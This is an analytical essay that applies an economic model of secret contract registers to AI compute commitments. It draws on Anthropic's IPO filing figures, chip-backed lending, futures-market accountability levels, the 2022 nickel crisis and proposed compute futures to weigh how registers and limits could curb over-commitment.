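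The body could also promise to pay if a counterparty defaults, as many clearing houses do. (Clearing houses register and settle trades between members of a market.) In the model, nobody defaults in equilibrium, so the body can make this promise without any capital, and the secrecy result still holds. If it does set capital aside, the promise becomes credible even for a counterparty known to have signed elsewhere. Firms then have no reason to refuse such a counterparty, so the body can publish its tallies. Setting capital aside is costly, though, because it could have been invested.

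### Several bodies instead of one

The mechanism doesn't need a single register. According to Leitner, four bodies that each allow one contract can also impose a limit of four. A firm arrives at one of them at random, then signs and reports there. If it wants to cheat, it can visit the other three and sign four contracts in all, or five if it keeps the first one secret, as before.

The bodies' limits still have to add up to the right total. If a fifth body opened with its own limit of 1, firms could sign five reported contracts, and defaulting would be profitable. So someone has to coordinate the limits, even if the bodies share no reports.

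Firms must not be able to check each other's records at all the bodies. If A could see whether B had reached the limit at each of the four, it could count B's contracts, which would have the same effect as publishing the tally. Leitner suggests that a fee for looking up another body's records would be enough to prevent this, since honest firms expect to find nothing and would not pay it.

### What firms do without a body to report to

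Without reports, firms have to protect themselves with collateral. A firm can't default on cash it has already handed over, and because it starts with only one dollar, having to post cash for each contract also limits how many it can sign. But cash held as collateral earns nothing, while a project turns each dollar into R.

Leitner derives the smallest amount of collateral that keeps firms honest. If c is the amount that each firm posts, then

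c = (B − √(B² − 8(R − 1)L)) / (4(R − 1)), where B = 2(R − 1) + L + 2

With R = 2 and L = 0.45, c is about 10.6 cents. Each firm promises its counterparty 29.6 cents, of which 19 cents have no collateral behind them. A cheat could sign about 9.4 such contracts (the formula allows fractions) before its dollar ran out. It would expect to end up with 1.894 dollars, exactly the same as an honest firm.

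Reporting therefore raises each firm's total from 1.894 to 2 dollars. A firm could earn 1.69 dollars alone, so the contracts are worth 31 cents to it. Without a reporting body, it loses about a third of that benefit.

Reporting does not remove the need for collateral if R is below 1 + L/2, because even a single contract is then worth defaulting on. With R = 1.20 and L = 0.45, a firm must post about 2.4 cents of collateral when everyone reports and about 16 cents when nobody does.

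The gain from reporting is largest in liquid markets, where firms can find partners easily and sign contracts cheaply. If each contract takes 10 cents' worth of time and effort to arrange, a cheat has less reason to sign many, and the collateral needed without reports in the R = 2 example falls from 10.6 cents to about 6. At 22.5 cents per contract the problem disappears, because a cheat can expect to gain only that much from one more counterparty. In an older line of theory, by contrast, intermediaries are useful because trading is expensive. Leitner notes that the London Clearing House began to clear interest rate swaps only after they had become standardised and liquid. This fits the prediction, but it is one case, and standard products are easier to clear for other reasons too.

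### What the body cannot learn

Reports of this kind can reveal only what two firms both know, such as the fact that they signed a contract. Only the firm itself knows whether it invested its dollar or spent it, so the body has to set the limit so that firms prefer to invest.

The body also has to know how much money each firm started with. Leitner extends the model to firms with different amounts of money by having each show its cash to the body, which scales the contract and the limit to match. A firm can hide some of its money, but doing so only reduces what it can sign. It could gain, however, by overstating what it has. Suppose a firm with 50 cents could pass itself off as one with a dollar. It would end up with $1 if it invested honestly, but could expect $1.40 if it spent the 50 cents and defaulted on four full-sized contracts. The body must therefore verify each firm's funds itself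 rather than rely on voluntary reports. Borrowed money is less of a problem, because a lender has the same reason as any other counterparty to report its loan.

### Other work on hidden contracts

Several economists have studied nonexclusive contracts without finding a role for such a body. Leitner attributes the difference to what firms can observe in each model. In Bizer and DeMarzo's 1992 model, a borrower takes loans one after another, and each new lender can see the earlier loans, which have priority. A new loan still hurts the earlier lenders, because a borrower with more debt puts in less effort. But nothing is hidden, so a register would add no information. Reporting helps when contracts are secret, but it doesn't solve every problem that arises when a borrower can sign with many lenders.

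The closest later model is in *Counterparty risk externality* (Acharya and Bisin, 2014), which also uses AIG as its example. Insurers in the model collect premiums today and may be unable to pay claims tomorrow. Each additional policy an insurer sells makes it less likely to pay the earlier ones in full, but in an opaque market the price of a policy can't depend on how many others the insurer has sold.

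In the numerical example, the insurers have 10 dollars available in a bad year, enough to honour ten contracts of one dollar each. If bankruptcy costs them 0.5 per contract, they sell about 11 and pay out 91 cents on each. If it costs them 0.01, they sell about 548 and pay out 2 cents on each. Buyers foresee the lower payout and pay much less for each contract, so they end up equally well off in both cases. The insurers bear the loss through bankruptcy costs, which they could have avoided by selling only ten contracts.

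This supports Leitner's view that hidden contracts lead firms to promise too much, even when nobody is fooled. But Acharya and Bisin propose nearly the opposite remedy. They want the whole market to see every position, so that the price of a policy falls as soon as the insurer has sold more cover than it can pay out on, and selling more brings in no extra money. In general, buyers must also know the positions of the insurer's counterparties and of the firms behind them.

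The two remedies are compatible because they assume the central body can see different things. In Acharya and Bisin's model, it already sees every trade, so publication can't discourage anyone from reporting. In Leitner's model, it knows only what firms choose to report, and publication would remove their reason to report. The case for secrecy therefore becomes weaker as a body becomes able to observe contracts itself.

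Acharya and Bisin also find that collateral may not be enough. When bankruptcy costs an insurer little, the collateral needed to keep it honest can exceed what it owns, or can limit it to selling less insurance than would be efficient. They consider another rule that makes a bankrupt firm pay its registered contracts before its unregistered ones. This would give counterparties a direct reason to register, even if they did not fear being cheated by a particular partner. They find that the rule reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

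Economists disagree about whether such problems justify making central clearing compulsory. In *Nirvana Is Just a Band*, Pirrong (2009) was sceptical of an earlier version of the argument by Acharya and other co-authors. In *A Model of Central Clearing for Derivatives Trading*, Koeppl and Monnet (2009) defend clearing on different grounds, emphasising that a clearing house can spread the risk of default across many traders even if it doesn't discover hidden contracts.

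Sharing losses can weaken the incentive to report voluntarily. *Transparency and collateral* (Antinolfi, Carapella and Carli, 2022) examines lenders who can pay to find out how reliable a borrower is. If a clearing house spreads losses among all lenders, each has less reason to find out or to pass on what it knows, and lenders may then prefer to deal with borrowers directly. A reporting body that also insured its members would have to ensure that a firm still lost something if it failed to report a counterparty that then defaulted.

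## Whether the mechanism works for compute

Nobody appears to have published a version of Leitner's model for compute. Carrying it over is therefore inference, and it rests on five premises:

1. A party loses money if its counterparty makes too many other deals.
2. It can protect itself by reporting its own deal.
3. The reporting body can keep its tallies secret and commit to its rule in advance.
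4. Contracts are similar enough to count against one limit.
5. The gain from cheating is finite, and the body can calculate it.

How far these hold depends on what the limit is for. Leitner distinguishes in passing between two kinds of position limit in financial markets. Some clearing houses, including those in Sydney and Hong Kong, tie limits to a member's capital so that the member can't promise more than it can pay. Exchanges and regulators also limit speculative positions to stop traders from manipulating prices. Leitner's model covers only the first kind. A cap on what an AI developer may owe its suppliers is of that kind. A cap on how much compute the developer may have is closer to a limit on speculation, because it protects people outside the contract.

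### One developer, many suppliers

Anthropic published its commitments in autumn 2026 as it prepared to go public. Its filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Revenue for the nine months to September was $33.2 billion. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) draws on the prospectus and other outlets' analysis of it to name the main suppliers behind a slightly earlier total of $895.4 billion.

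| Supplier | Billions of dollars | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about 161 | Equipment leases |
| Google | at least 121.3 | To July 2033, payable even if unused |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | Can end on 90 days' notice from March |
| Amazon | 110 | To April 2036, payable even if unused |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | From November 2026, payable even if unused |
| Nscale | 44.6 | To 2033 |
| Lambda | 41.3 | To 2034 |

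Anthropic is not close to default, since it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and $70.7 billion falls due in the following year. The strain would come later, once the suppliers deliver. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals will then cost an average of $103 billion a year, while revenue in the second quarter ran at about $46 billion a year. Revenue is growing fast, but many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave at little or no notice (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026), and Anthropic can't do the same with most of its suppliers.

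Suppose a developer in this position owes $103 billion in a year and can pay only $80 billion. If its suppliers share the money in proportion to their claims, each receives 78 cents on the dollar. Another supplier's contract for $20 billion a year would cut that to 65 cents. An existing supplier with a $20 billion claim would then lose about $2.5 billion, far more than any plausible cost of sending a report.

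OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has committed to spend more relative to its revenue. PitchBook's *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026) puts its infrastructure obligations at over $1.15 trillion in April 2026. The Oracle contract alone requires $60 billion a year from 2027, more than OpenAI projects in net revenue for that year. When the total was closer to $1 trillion, The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* quoted the analyst Gil Luria as saying the company was "in no position to make any of these commitments".

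Lenders further along the chain are exposed too. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) observes that the tenant's promise to pay allows the owners to borrow. *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that Oracle sold $18 billion in bonds to pay for its commitments to OpenAI. A group of bondholders has since sued Oracle over an $18 billion bond sale, accusing it of a lack of candour (Frumes, Hoffman and Tomassian, *Oracle lawsuit highlights risks of building for the AI boom*).

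Some loans use the chips themselves as collateral. Kruppa's *Chip-Backed Borrowing Boom Propels AI Computing Startups* counts more than $20 billion of these loans and reports that the London cloud company Fluidstack has approval to borrow over $10 billion against its Nvidia chips. Even with this collateral, the lender depends mostly on the customer renting the chips. *How the GPU Became Collateral*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, compares loans to the cloud company CoreWeave that were backed by the same chips. Their interest margins ranged from 2.25 to 5.5 percentage points, depending largely on which customer's contract supported the loan and how long that contract ran. A lender that prices loans on the customer's credit has good reason to care about the customer's other commitments.

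Broadcom has guaranteed part of Anthropic's chip leases. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion.

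The premise that other deals do harm therefore largely holds for compute, with one qualification. In Leitner's model an honest firm has no use for a second contract, but an AI developer can sell what it makes with more compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity because demand had exceeded what its long-term contracts could supply. Suppliers would presumably welcome a deal like that and object only to commitments that grow faster than the revenue they bring in.

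### The same chips pledged twice

A borrower can also promise the same asset as collateral to two lenders, each of which believes it has the first claim. *MFS's Collapse Refuels Double-Pledging Concerns Within the Private Credit Industry*, by the American law firm Manatt, describes three recent cases of alleged misconduct in private credit (lending by investment funds and other non-banks). Banks reported heavy losses in the MFS case. None of the three cases involved AI chips.

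The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, warns in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that chip makers, cloud companies and AI laboratories rarely disclose the terms of their deals properly, "with risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times". The report gives no example, and as of November 2026 there appears to be no documented case of a company pledging the same AI chips to two lenders or selling the same reserved capacity twice.

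The conditions for one exist. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that works on such loans, notes that different borrowers sometimes finance different parts of a single site, with one loan for the campus and another for the chips. Lenders may then have to establish which machines in a building belong to whom. A register of chips by serial number would help. It would be a simpler tool than Leitner's because it would match assets to lenders and would not need to keep anyone's tally secret.

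### Whether a report protects the supplier

In Leitner's model a report protects the firm that sends it because silence would leave its counterparty with exactly enough room to make default worthwhile. The contracts there are all the same size. In the model the gain from default depends on the total promised, so the condition can be extended to contracts of different sizes, although Leitner does not do this. Let D be the total above which default pays, M the limit and q the size of one contract. The supplier has a reason to report only if

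D − q < M ≤ D

Suppose default becomes profitable above $10 billion. A provider with a $2 billion contract will report if the limit is above $8 billion and no higher than $10 billion. For a provider with a $50 million contract, the limit must be above $9.95 billion, so the body would have to know the right figure to within half a percent. Otherwise the small provider is safe whether it reports or not, unless it suspects that many others are silent too. Real providers differ in size by at least this much, and nobody could estimate D that precisely for an AI developer.

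Suppliers of the largest developers also probably do not fear a planned default. At the top of its price range, Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion, and its owners would lose most of that if they walked away from its contracts. The danger to its suppliers is that it sincerely overestimates what it will be able to pay for. The Bank for International Settlements warns that intense competition may lead AI firms to over-commit to projects with uncertain returns.

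Leitner's limit works without binding in ordinary trade because a partner whose contract goes unreported will cheat. A developer that fully intends to pay won't change its plans because one contract is missing from a tally, so its supplier gains from reporting only if the limit will stop some later contract. For such developers, the limit would have to bind in ordinary trade. This suggests that Leitner's version fits best where a small buyer with little to lose signs similar contracts with several providers in quick succession, like the start-up that promised the same revenue three times.

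Lenders have found other protection in the meantime. Lambda, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, began raising a $917 million loan in 2026 to buy more. The Next Web's *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips* reports that the loan runs for 4.4 years instead of the usual seven, and that Lambda repays all of it in instalments over that term. CoreWeave's lenders confine their collateral to one special-purpose company and its customer contract. The banks behind a $15 billion credit line for Anthropic hold guarantees and security interests, which they will release if two of the three main rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026).

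These arrangements weaken the case for a reporting body. Unlike the idle cash in Leitner's model, chips can serve as collateral while running, so a supplier without a register to rely on gives up less than the model implies. But a lender with a claim on the chips can still lose money if customers stop paying and the resale price falls at the same time.

### Secret tallies and unlike contracts

Until recently, suppliers had to guess at Anthropic's total compute purchases. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, assembled the total from other companies' filings. The debt of one chip-leasing vehicle was spread across four filings, and a CoreWeave contract reported at $6.8 billion appeared in a press release but not in CoreWeave's SEC filings.

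Anthropic's first public filing, on 26 October, blacked out the total for its compute commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports two estimates from that time, at least $518 billion from Reuters and up to $807 billion from MarketWatch. A week later the company gave the figure as $895.4 billion. OpenAI has not made a public filing of this kind, and outside totals for it still differ widely. PitchBook gives $1.15 trillion, while Augment's *OpenAI* relays a report, based on unaudited accounts, of about $665 billion in purchase commitments at the end of March 2026.

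Anthropic's disclosure was mandatory, because American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to file a registration statement. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. A reporting body couldn't keep such a company's total secret. Revealing the total would probably do less damage than it does in the model, because everyone expects a large developer to have several suppliers.

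The harder requirement is that the body must not intervene while a buyer it suspects keeps signing contracts up to the limit. A private intermediary might manage that, but a government agency would struggle to explain afterwards why it had watched a default build up and warned nobody. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, has proposed a national register of advanced AI models whose contents only the government would see. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares this confidentiality with the way tax authorities handle commercial details, so there is precedent for the secrecy. But Hadfield wants the register so that the state can act on what it learns, whereas Leitner's mechanism requires the body to commit not to act on its suspicions.

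The commitments are also hard to count. Of the $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, which leaves $681.6 billion that is more or less firm. The total also excludes between $125 billion and $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive from 2028 to 2031. A body that only counted contracts or added up their headline values would learn little about whether the company could pay. It would need a schedule of payments covering loans and leases as well as cloud contracts, with a rule for discounting the conditional payments. Leitner accepts that a firm's incentive to default may depend on its activities in several markets.

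Compute contracts may become more standardised. Gupta's *AI compute has a governance problem* reports that three regulated exchanges have announced competing compute derivatives. A futures contract needs a defined unit, so these products might give a reporting body something comparable to count. But they would not make it easier to compare a ten-year data-centre lease with a cloud contract that can end on 90 days' notice.

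### An agreement to hold back

Suppose four developers agree to own no more than a million H100-equivalents each, and one orders another 200,000. The buyer pays the seller on delivery, so the harm falls only on the three rivals and the public.

In Leitner's model, two firms that hide a contract have reason to fear each other. With compute, the developer breaks only its promise to the other developers and keeps all its promises to the seller. A higher limit gives the developer more room, but that doesn't threaten the seller, so no limit gives the seller a reason to report.

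Some of the other premises hold up better, but this makes little difference. Chips are easier to add up than debts, because total processing performance (TPP) can be compared across chip models, and the body has no particular reason to publish its totals. But the gain from cheating may be impossible to estimate. The Bank for International Settlements suggests that the investment race stems partly from a belief that a few firms with superior technology will dominate the market. A developer that believes this would place enormous value on getting ahead.

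Sellers who supply on credit are a partial exception. A provider with years of payments still to come might want to register its contract to protect itself as a creditor, and the same register could then be used to add up compute. Sellers would register most contracts below the agreed limit, but not the one that breaks it, because they would rather make that sale without protection than have it refused.

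### Giving the seller something to lose

A scheme for this second case therefore has to create the motive on which the mechanism depends. One option is Leitner's clause that voids an unreported contract. But two parties who want secrecy can leave the clause out, so a statute would have to make every unregistered compute contract unenforceable.

Such a statute would have the most effect on long contracts. Suppose a provider has built a data centre for a customer who owes it $200 million over three years. If the contract is unregistered and the market price of compute falls, the customer can walk away, so the provider will insist on registering. The statute would have much less effect on cash sales, which are over once the chips and the money have changed hands. Parties who trust each other can also manage without a court. Leitner cites the US Justice Department's account of a secret oral "handshake"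 in which Enron, the energy company that later collapsed, allegedly promised Merrill Lynch a return on an investment. Reporting would formally remain optional, but hardly any large supplier could do business without enforceable contracts, so suppliers would often have little real choice.

Priority for registered creditors is a gentler measure with a long history. Hadfield points to the public registries that let lenders take security over machinery, inventory and money owed by customers. A lender who registers a claim generally ranks ahead of one who registers later or not at all. Extending this priority to compute suppliers would take a change in insolvency law, because two parties can't lower other creditors' ranking by agreement between themselves.

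The start-up in the example can pay $300 million but owes three providers $200 million each. Equal sharing gives each provider $100 million. If providers are instead paid in the order they registered, the first receives its full $200 million, the second $100 million and the third nothing. A third provider that checked the register would refuse to sign, and the first two would have a strong reason to register early. This rule needs no secret tally, though Acharya and Bisin's finding about a similar rule suggests that some over-promising would remain.

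This repair leaves the most freedom of the four, since a creditor who doesn't report pays no fine and loses only its priority for repayment if the buyer becomes insolvent. It is conditional reporting, as defined earlier. It would do almost nothing to enforce an agreement to hold back, because a seller who has already been paid has no claim to rank, and a seller to a very rich developer may not worry about insolvency.

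A chip designer could use its market power to enforce registration without a law. It could refuse warranty service, software updates or future deliveries when a sale wasn't registered. This would affect even cash sales, because the buyer would have no support for its machines and the distributor would risk its next allocation. Nvidia's market share would give such a threat some force, and in Lambda's case Nvidia is also an investor, a supplier and the largest customer. But nobody has shown that Nvidia would want to use its position this way, and it would be policing sales that earn it money.

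The threat to refuse unregistered buyers is also weaker against a buyer with alternatives. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so if one designer refused to supply it, it might just buy from the others. If all four designers agreed to refuse unregistered buyers, they would probably need the approval of competition authorities. Participation would be voluntary for the designers but effectively compulsory for a cloud company that can use only Nvidia chips.

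The remaining fix is to make the seller liable for an unregistered sale. Hadfield proposes something similar for AI models, with penalties for commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is registered, just as employers face penalties if they fail to check that a new worker may lawfully work. For compute, the roles would be reversed, and the seller would have to check the buyer's registration before delivery. Hadfield also notes that suspending a model's registration could serve as an "off-switch", since buyers would have to stop using the model. Suspending a compute buyer's registration could likewise halt deliveries to that buyer, though this extension is also an inference.

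How large the penalty must be depends on how often the authorities catch offenders. If p is the chance of detection, F the combined penalty for buyer and seller, and G what the two gain together from silence, reporting is worthwhile only if

p × F > G

Suppose the 200,000 extra chips are worth $5 billion to the pair and the authorities detect one such sale in five. To deter the sale, the penalty must then exceed $25 billion. Few distributors have nearly that much, and a company can't lose more than it has, so the penalty would have to fall on the developer, the chip designer or a large cloud provider. The law would also have to penalise carelessness, because under the present American standard of wilful breach a seller is better off not asking questions, as Grunewald and Fist observed about export controls.

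A rule of this kind punishes sellers who don't report, so reporting is no longer voluntary. It also needs a legislature, inspectors and some legal authority over foreign sellers. Lawmakers could soften it by making sellers liable for the consequences of a sale only if they had failed to register it. Registration would then be optional and would protect sellers from liability, but that protection would be worth having only if courts could put a price on the harm that an extra 200,000 chips had done to the rest of the world.

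## What a limit can do when nobody is forced to obey it

Making sellers liable or ranking registered creditors first would require a change in the law. A reporting body without such a law can still set a limit, but the limit's effect depends on what happens to a buyer who exceeds it. Unlike an advisory limit, a slack limit and a hard cap are both enforced. Futures exchanges use accountability levels, and a party that exceeds one must answer questions but is allowed to do so.

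An imaginary developer, Alder, normally has 25 million TPP of compute. The reporting body sets the limit at 40 million, or about 2,500 H100s. Alder then signs more contracts than usual, and its total rises to 36 million, then 40 million and finally 44 million.

| Kind of limit | 36 million (90%) | 40 million (100%) | 44 million (110%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack limit | The body registers the contracts | The body registers them and lists Alder as having reached the limit | The body refuses the last contract, and Alder loses whatever depends on registration |
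| Advisory limit | The body records the total | The body records the total | The body may publish the excess, but the contract stands |
| Accountability level | The body records the total | The body records the total | The contract stands, but Alder must explain it and may have to stop adding |
| Hard cap | Alder can buy more | Alder has to stop, although it wants more | Alder has broken a rule and faces a penalty or a forced sale |

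The same limit can be slack or a hard cap, depending on how much compute Alder wants. If its needs grow by half each year, it will want 37.5 million TPP after one year and about 56 million after two, and by then the limit of 40 million will hold it back. Leitner's mechanism usually relies on the spare room below the limit to make suppliers fear an unreported contract, so a compute register would have to revise its limit often.

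### Levels that trigger questions

A futures contract fixes a price today for something that the parties will deliver, or settle in cash, on a later date. CME Group runs several futures exchanges, and its *Position Limits and Accountability Levels* (2025) explains how it treats large holdings. A trader who exceeds a position limit without an exemption breaks Rule 562. Traders can exceed an accountability level without breaking a rule, but the exchange may then ask about the position, the strategy behind it and any business risk that it hedges. If they don't answer, the exchange can discipline them and order them to reduce the position.

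Anyone above the level is also treated as having agreed in advance to obey if the exchange orders them to stop adding to the position, keep it below a given size or reduce it. CME says it would generally contact the trader before giving such an order.

Nodal Exchange's *Rulebook Appendix C* lists accountability levels and position limits for futures on carbon allowances from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, an emissions market in the north-eastern United States. For 2025 allowances, the accountability level is 25,000 lots (contracts) in a single month and 40,000 across all months. In the spot month, when a contract is close to expiry, 25,000 lots becomes a position limit. Under CME's definitions, a trader holding 27,500 lots would therefore face questions for most of the contract's life and would breach the limit in the spot month.

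Nodal's reporting level for the same contract is only 25 lots, a thousandth of the single-month accountability level, so the exchange can track a growing position well before it is large enough to prompt questions. At CME, brokers and clearing members (the firms that settle trades) file the daily reports, so reporting doesn't depend on the trader's willingness. Once a trader's position in one month's contract is large enough to report, the report must cover all of that trader's futures in the product, however small.

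CME also adds together accounts under common control, accounts in which the same person owns at least 10 percent, and accounts whose owners act under an agreement. According to CME Group training material, a trader who exceeds a level by using several clearing firms loses confidentiality about the position. A compute buyer can hide its total by splitting orders, using subsidiaries or dealing with several suppliers, and these rules stop most of the equivalent tactics in futures trading.

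A compute register could copy the questions put to futures traders more easily than the orders to reduce their positions. A trader can often reduce a position within a day, but Alder can't hand back a half-built data centre. The register could realistically ask Alder only to stop adding compute, and Alder would have little reason to comply unless it would lose something by leaving the register.

Accountability levels also fit badly with Leitner's mechanism, because a formal limit of 60 million TPP loses its effect if suppliers expect the body to intervene at 40 million. Asking questions before the limit is reached is therefore better suited to a market where brokers must report anyway.

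### The nickel crisis of March 2022

An exchange can ask only about positions it knows of. In early 2022 several companies held large short positions in nickel, which lose money when the price rises. They had built up these positions well before March, ostensibly as hedges, according to a review by the consultancy Oliver Wyman quoted in investingLive's *LME publishes independent review of the 2022 nickel market fiasco* (2023). Some of the positions were on the London Metal Exchange (LME), and others were over the counter (OTC), meaning in private deals between two parties.

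Metal prices rose, partly because Russia had invaded Ukraine, and short holders had to pay more margin, the cash that covers possible losses on a position. On 7 March, some of the biggest short holders began to miss large margin payments on their OTC deals, according to Recycling Today's *LME nickel report finds outsized positions involved*. That day, one financial client with no material nickel position bought more than 2,000 lots, or 12,000 tonnes. This was 13 percent of net buying, which implies that net buying totalled roughly 92,000 tonnes.

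On 8 March the nickel price doubled within hours to more than $100,000 a tonne. The LME cancelled all of that day's nickel trades and suspended the market, its first such suspension since 1988, according to *LME to decide nickel reforms by end of first quarter*. According to Home (2023), the review found that four big short holders and one financial buyer were at the core of the crisis.

A month later, LME's *Nickel Interim Trading Measures and Independent Review* (2022) linked the events to large OTC short positions of which the exchange "had no visibility" before 8 March. This does not establish what share of the total the hidden positions made up.

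Oliver Wyman found that the risks were harder to see because holders had spread large positions across several LME members and between the exchange and the OTC market. According to City A.M.'s *Long-awaited report delivers damning verdict on LME nickel chaos*, Oliver Wyman also attributed the size of the short positions partly to the LME's failure to identify and deal with them as they grew. The LME had commissioned the review, which did not examine its decisions to suspend the market and cancel trades. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England had announced their own reviews of those decisions (LME, 2023).

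An accountability level that covered only exchange positions would not have solved the problem. If the level were 25,000 lots and a client held 10,000 on the exchange and 40,000 in private deals, the exchange would see a position at 40 percent of the level, while the client's total position would be at 200 percent.

After the crisis, the LME required daily reports of OTC nickel positions, and later extended OTC reporting to all its physically delivered metals. According to the South China Morning Post, the consultancy Oliver Wyman also raised the possibility of members notifying the exchange when a client's position reached a set size or the client missed a significant margin call. A compute register could use a similar rule, since a cloud provider learns of a customer's missed payment before the customer's other suppliers do.

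The counterparties to the private nickel deals had money at risk, yet the LME did not learn of the positions from them in time, so the risk of loss was evidently not enough to make them report voluntarily. But the LME kept no tally of private deals, so a report would not have protected the firm that sent it, whereas in Leitner's model it would.

### Futures on the price of compute

In 2026 several companies announced futures on the cost of renting AI chips. All the contracts in the table settle in cash.

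| Exchange | Price used for settlement | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CME Group's New York exchange, NYMEX | Silicon Data's indexes of on-demand rents for H100 and B200 chips | Planned for 5 October, still awaiting regulatory review in mid-November |
| Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) | Ornn's index of spot prices for several chip models | Plans announced in May |
| PM MTF, regulated in Cyprus | Compute Desk's indexes of reserved-capacity rents for four chip models | Open for trading by 3 December |

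ICE (2026) announced plans to launch GPU compute futures with Ornn, a company that builds financial markets for compute. Structured Retail Products' *ICE and Ornn plan GPU compute futures launch* lists the chips, from the RTX 5090 to the B200. Compute Desk (2026) describes the Cyprus contracts as the first compute futures on a trading venue regulated in the European Union, but gives no trading volumes.

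The American contracts have been delayed at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives. The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not have approval in time for its October launch. In *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, Bautzer (2026) reports that CME's Terry Duffy complained about the long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product. The CFTC's public consultation closed on 20 October (Baker Botts, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives*, 2026) and drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026).

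CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets each contract at 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip for one month. Monthly contracts would run up to 36 months ahead. If Alder expects to rent 250 H100s for a year, it can buy 250 contracts for each of the twelve months, 3,000 in all. If it buys them at $2.50 an hour and the index for one month settles at $3.00, each contract pays 730 × $0.50, or $365, and Alder receives $91,250 for that month. If its own rent has also risen by 50 cents an hour, the payment covers the increase exactly.

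CME's notice gives no position limit or accountability level for these contracts. CME Group (2026) says they would fall under NYMEX rules. The NYMEX rulebook covers position limits in Rule 559, accountability in Rule 560 and large-trader reports in Rule 561, but not every product has a limit or an accountability level. The CFTC asks in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) how to estimate the deliverable supply of compute, so that it can judge whether these contracts need either.

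Large-trader reports would show an exchange who held these futures, but not who had bought compute. An investment fund can hold 3,000 contracts without using any chips, and Alder can rent 250 chips without buying any futures. Compute Desk describes an AI company that buys futures before it books capacity. If Alder did the same, it could sell its futures once it signed a fixed-price lease, because it would no longer need protection against rising rents. Its reported position would then fall to zero just as it committed to the compute.

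These contracts also suit the largest purchases least. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* explains that the two indexes cover on-demand rents at smaller specialist clouds and leave out the "hyperscalers", the biggest cloud companies. Alder's rent under a ten-year lease from Google or Amazon may move quite differently from either index. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns that a hedge can fail if its index doesn't track the capacity a customer uses.

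Exchanges might learn more by questioning traders who want to exceed a position limit than by looking at their positions. Under CME's general rules, a hedger who wants to exceed a limit must apply for an exemption, and the exchange considers the hedger's business needs and finances. If compute futures had such a limit, a developer seeking an exemption might have to show the rental contracts behind its hedge. This reporting would apply only to those who wanted an unusually large hedge.

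The companies that publish price indexes already collect some contract data. Compute Desk says it builds its indexes from verified private transactions for bulk, reserved capacity. But an index needs prices and quantities, not each buyer's total. The CFTC asks how much price information comes from voluntary disclosure, and whether it should allow a contract to settle on data it may be unable to observe or verify. It also asks whether exchanges should have to arrange information-sharing with every compute provider whose prices enter an index. Such an arrangement would be closer to a register of purchases than the futures would.

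Private compute derivatives could leave the same kind of gap as the OTC nickel deals. In July 2026 the CFTC dropped a set of reporting requirements for physical commodity swaps, according to Traders Magazine's *CFTC Drops Reporting Requirements for Physical Commodity Swaps* (2026). A swap is a private contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed price for a changing one. Whether the change covers compute swaps depends on how the CFTC classifies them.

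### What can give an advisory limit force

If Alder exceeds an advisory limit, publicity matters only if someone who reads about it can cause problems for Alder. The publicity may even help Alder, because customers and investors could see a large amount of compute as a sign of strength. AI companies already announce big compute contracts in press releases.

A large customer can make it expensive for a developer to exceed the limit. For example, a government might buy AI services only from developers below 40 million TPP. Suppose that business earns Alder $20 million a year. Alder will stay below the limit if the extra 4 million TPP would earn it $15 million, but will give up the government's business if the extra compute would earn $50 million. The limit is still legally advisory, but it can be nearly compulsory for a company that depends on public contracts.

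Lenders could write the limit into their contracts, so that exceeding it raises Alder's interest rate or lets them demand more collateral. Credit ratings already work this way. A rating is only an opinion, but Anthropic's banks have agreed to release their security if the company's ratings are good enough. Lenders have much more reason to enforce a limit on what a developer owes than one meant to protect the public, since a developer that holds more compute than its rivals may be a better borrower.

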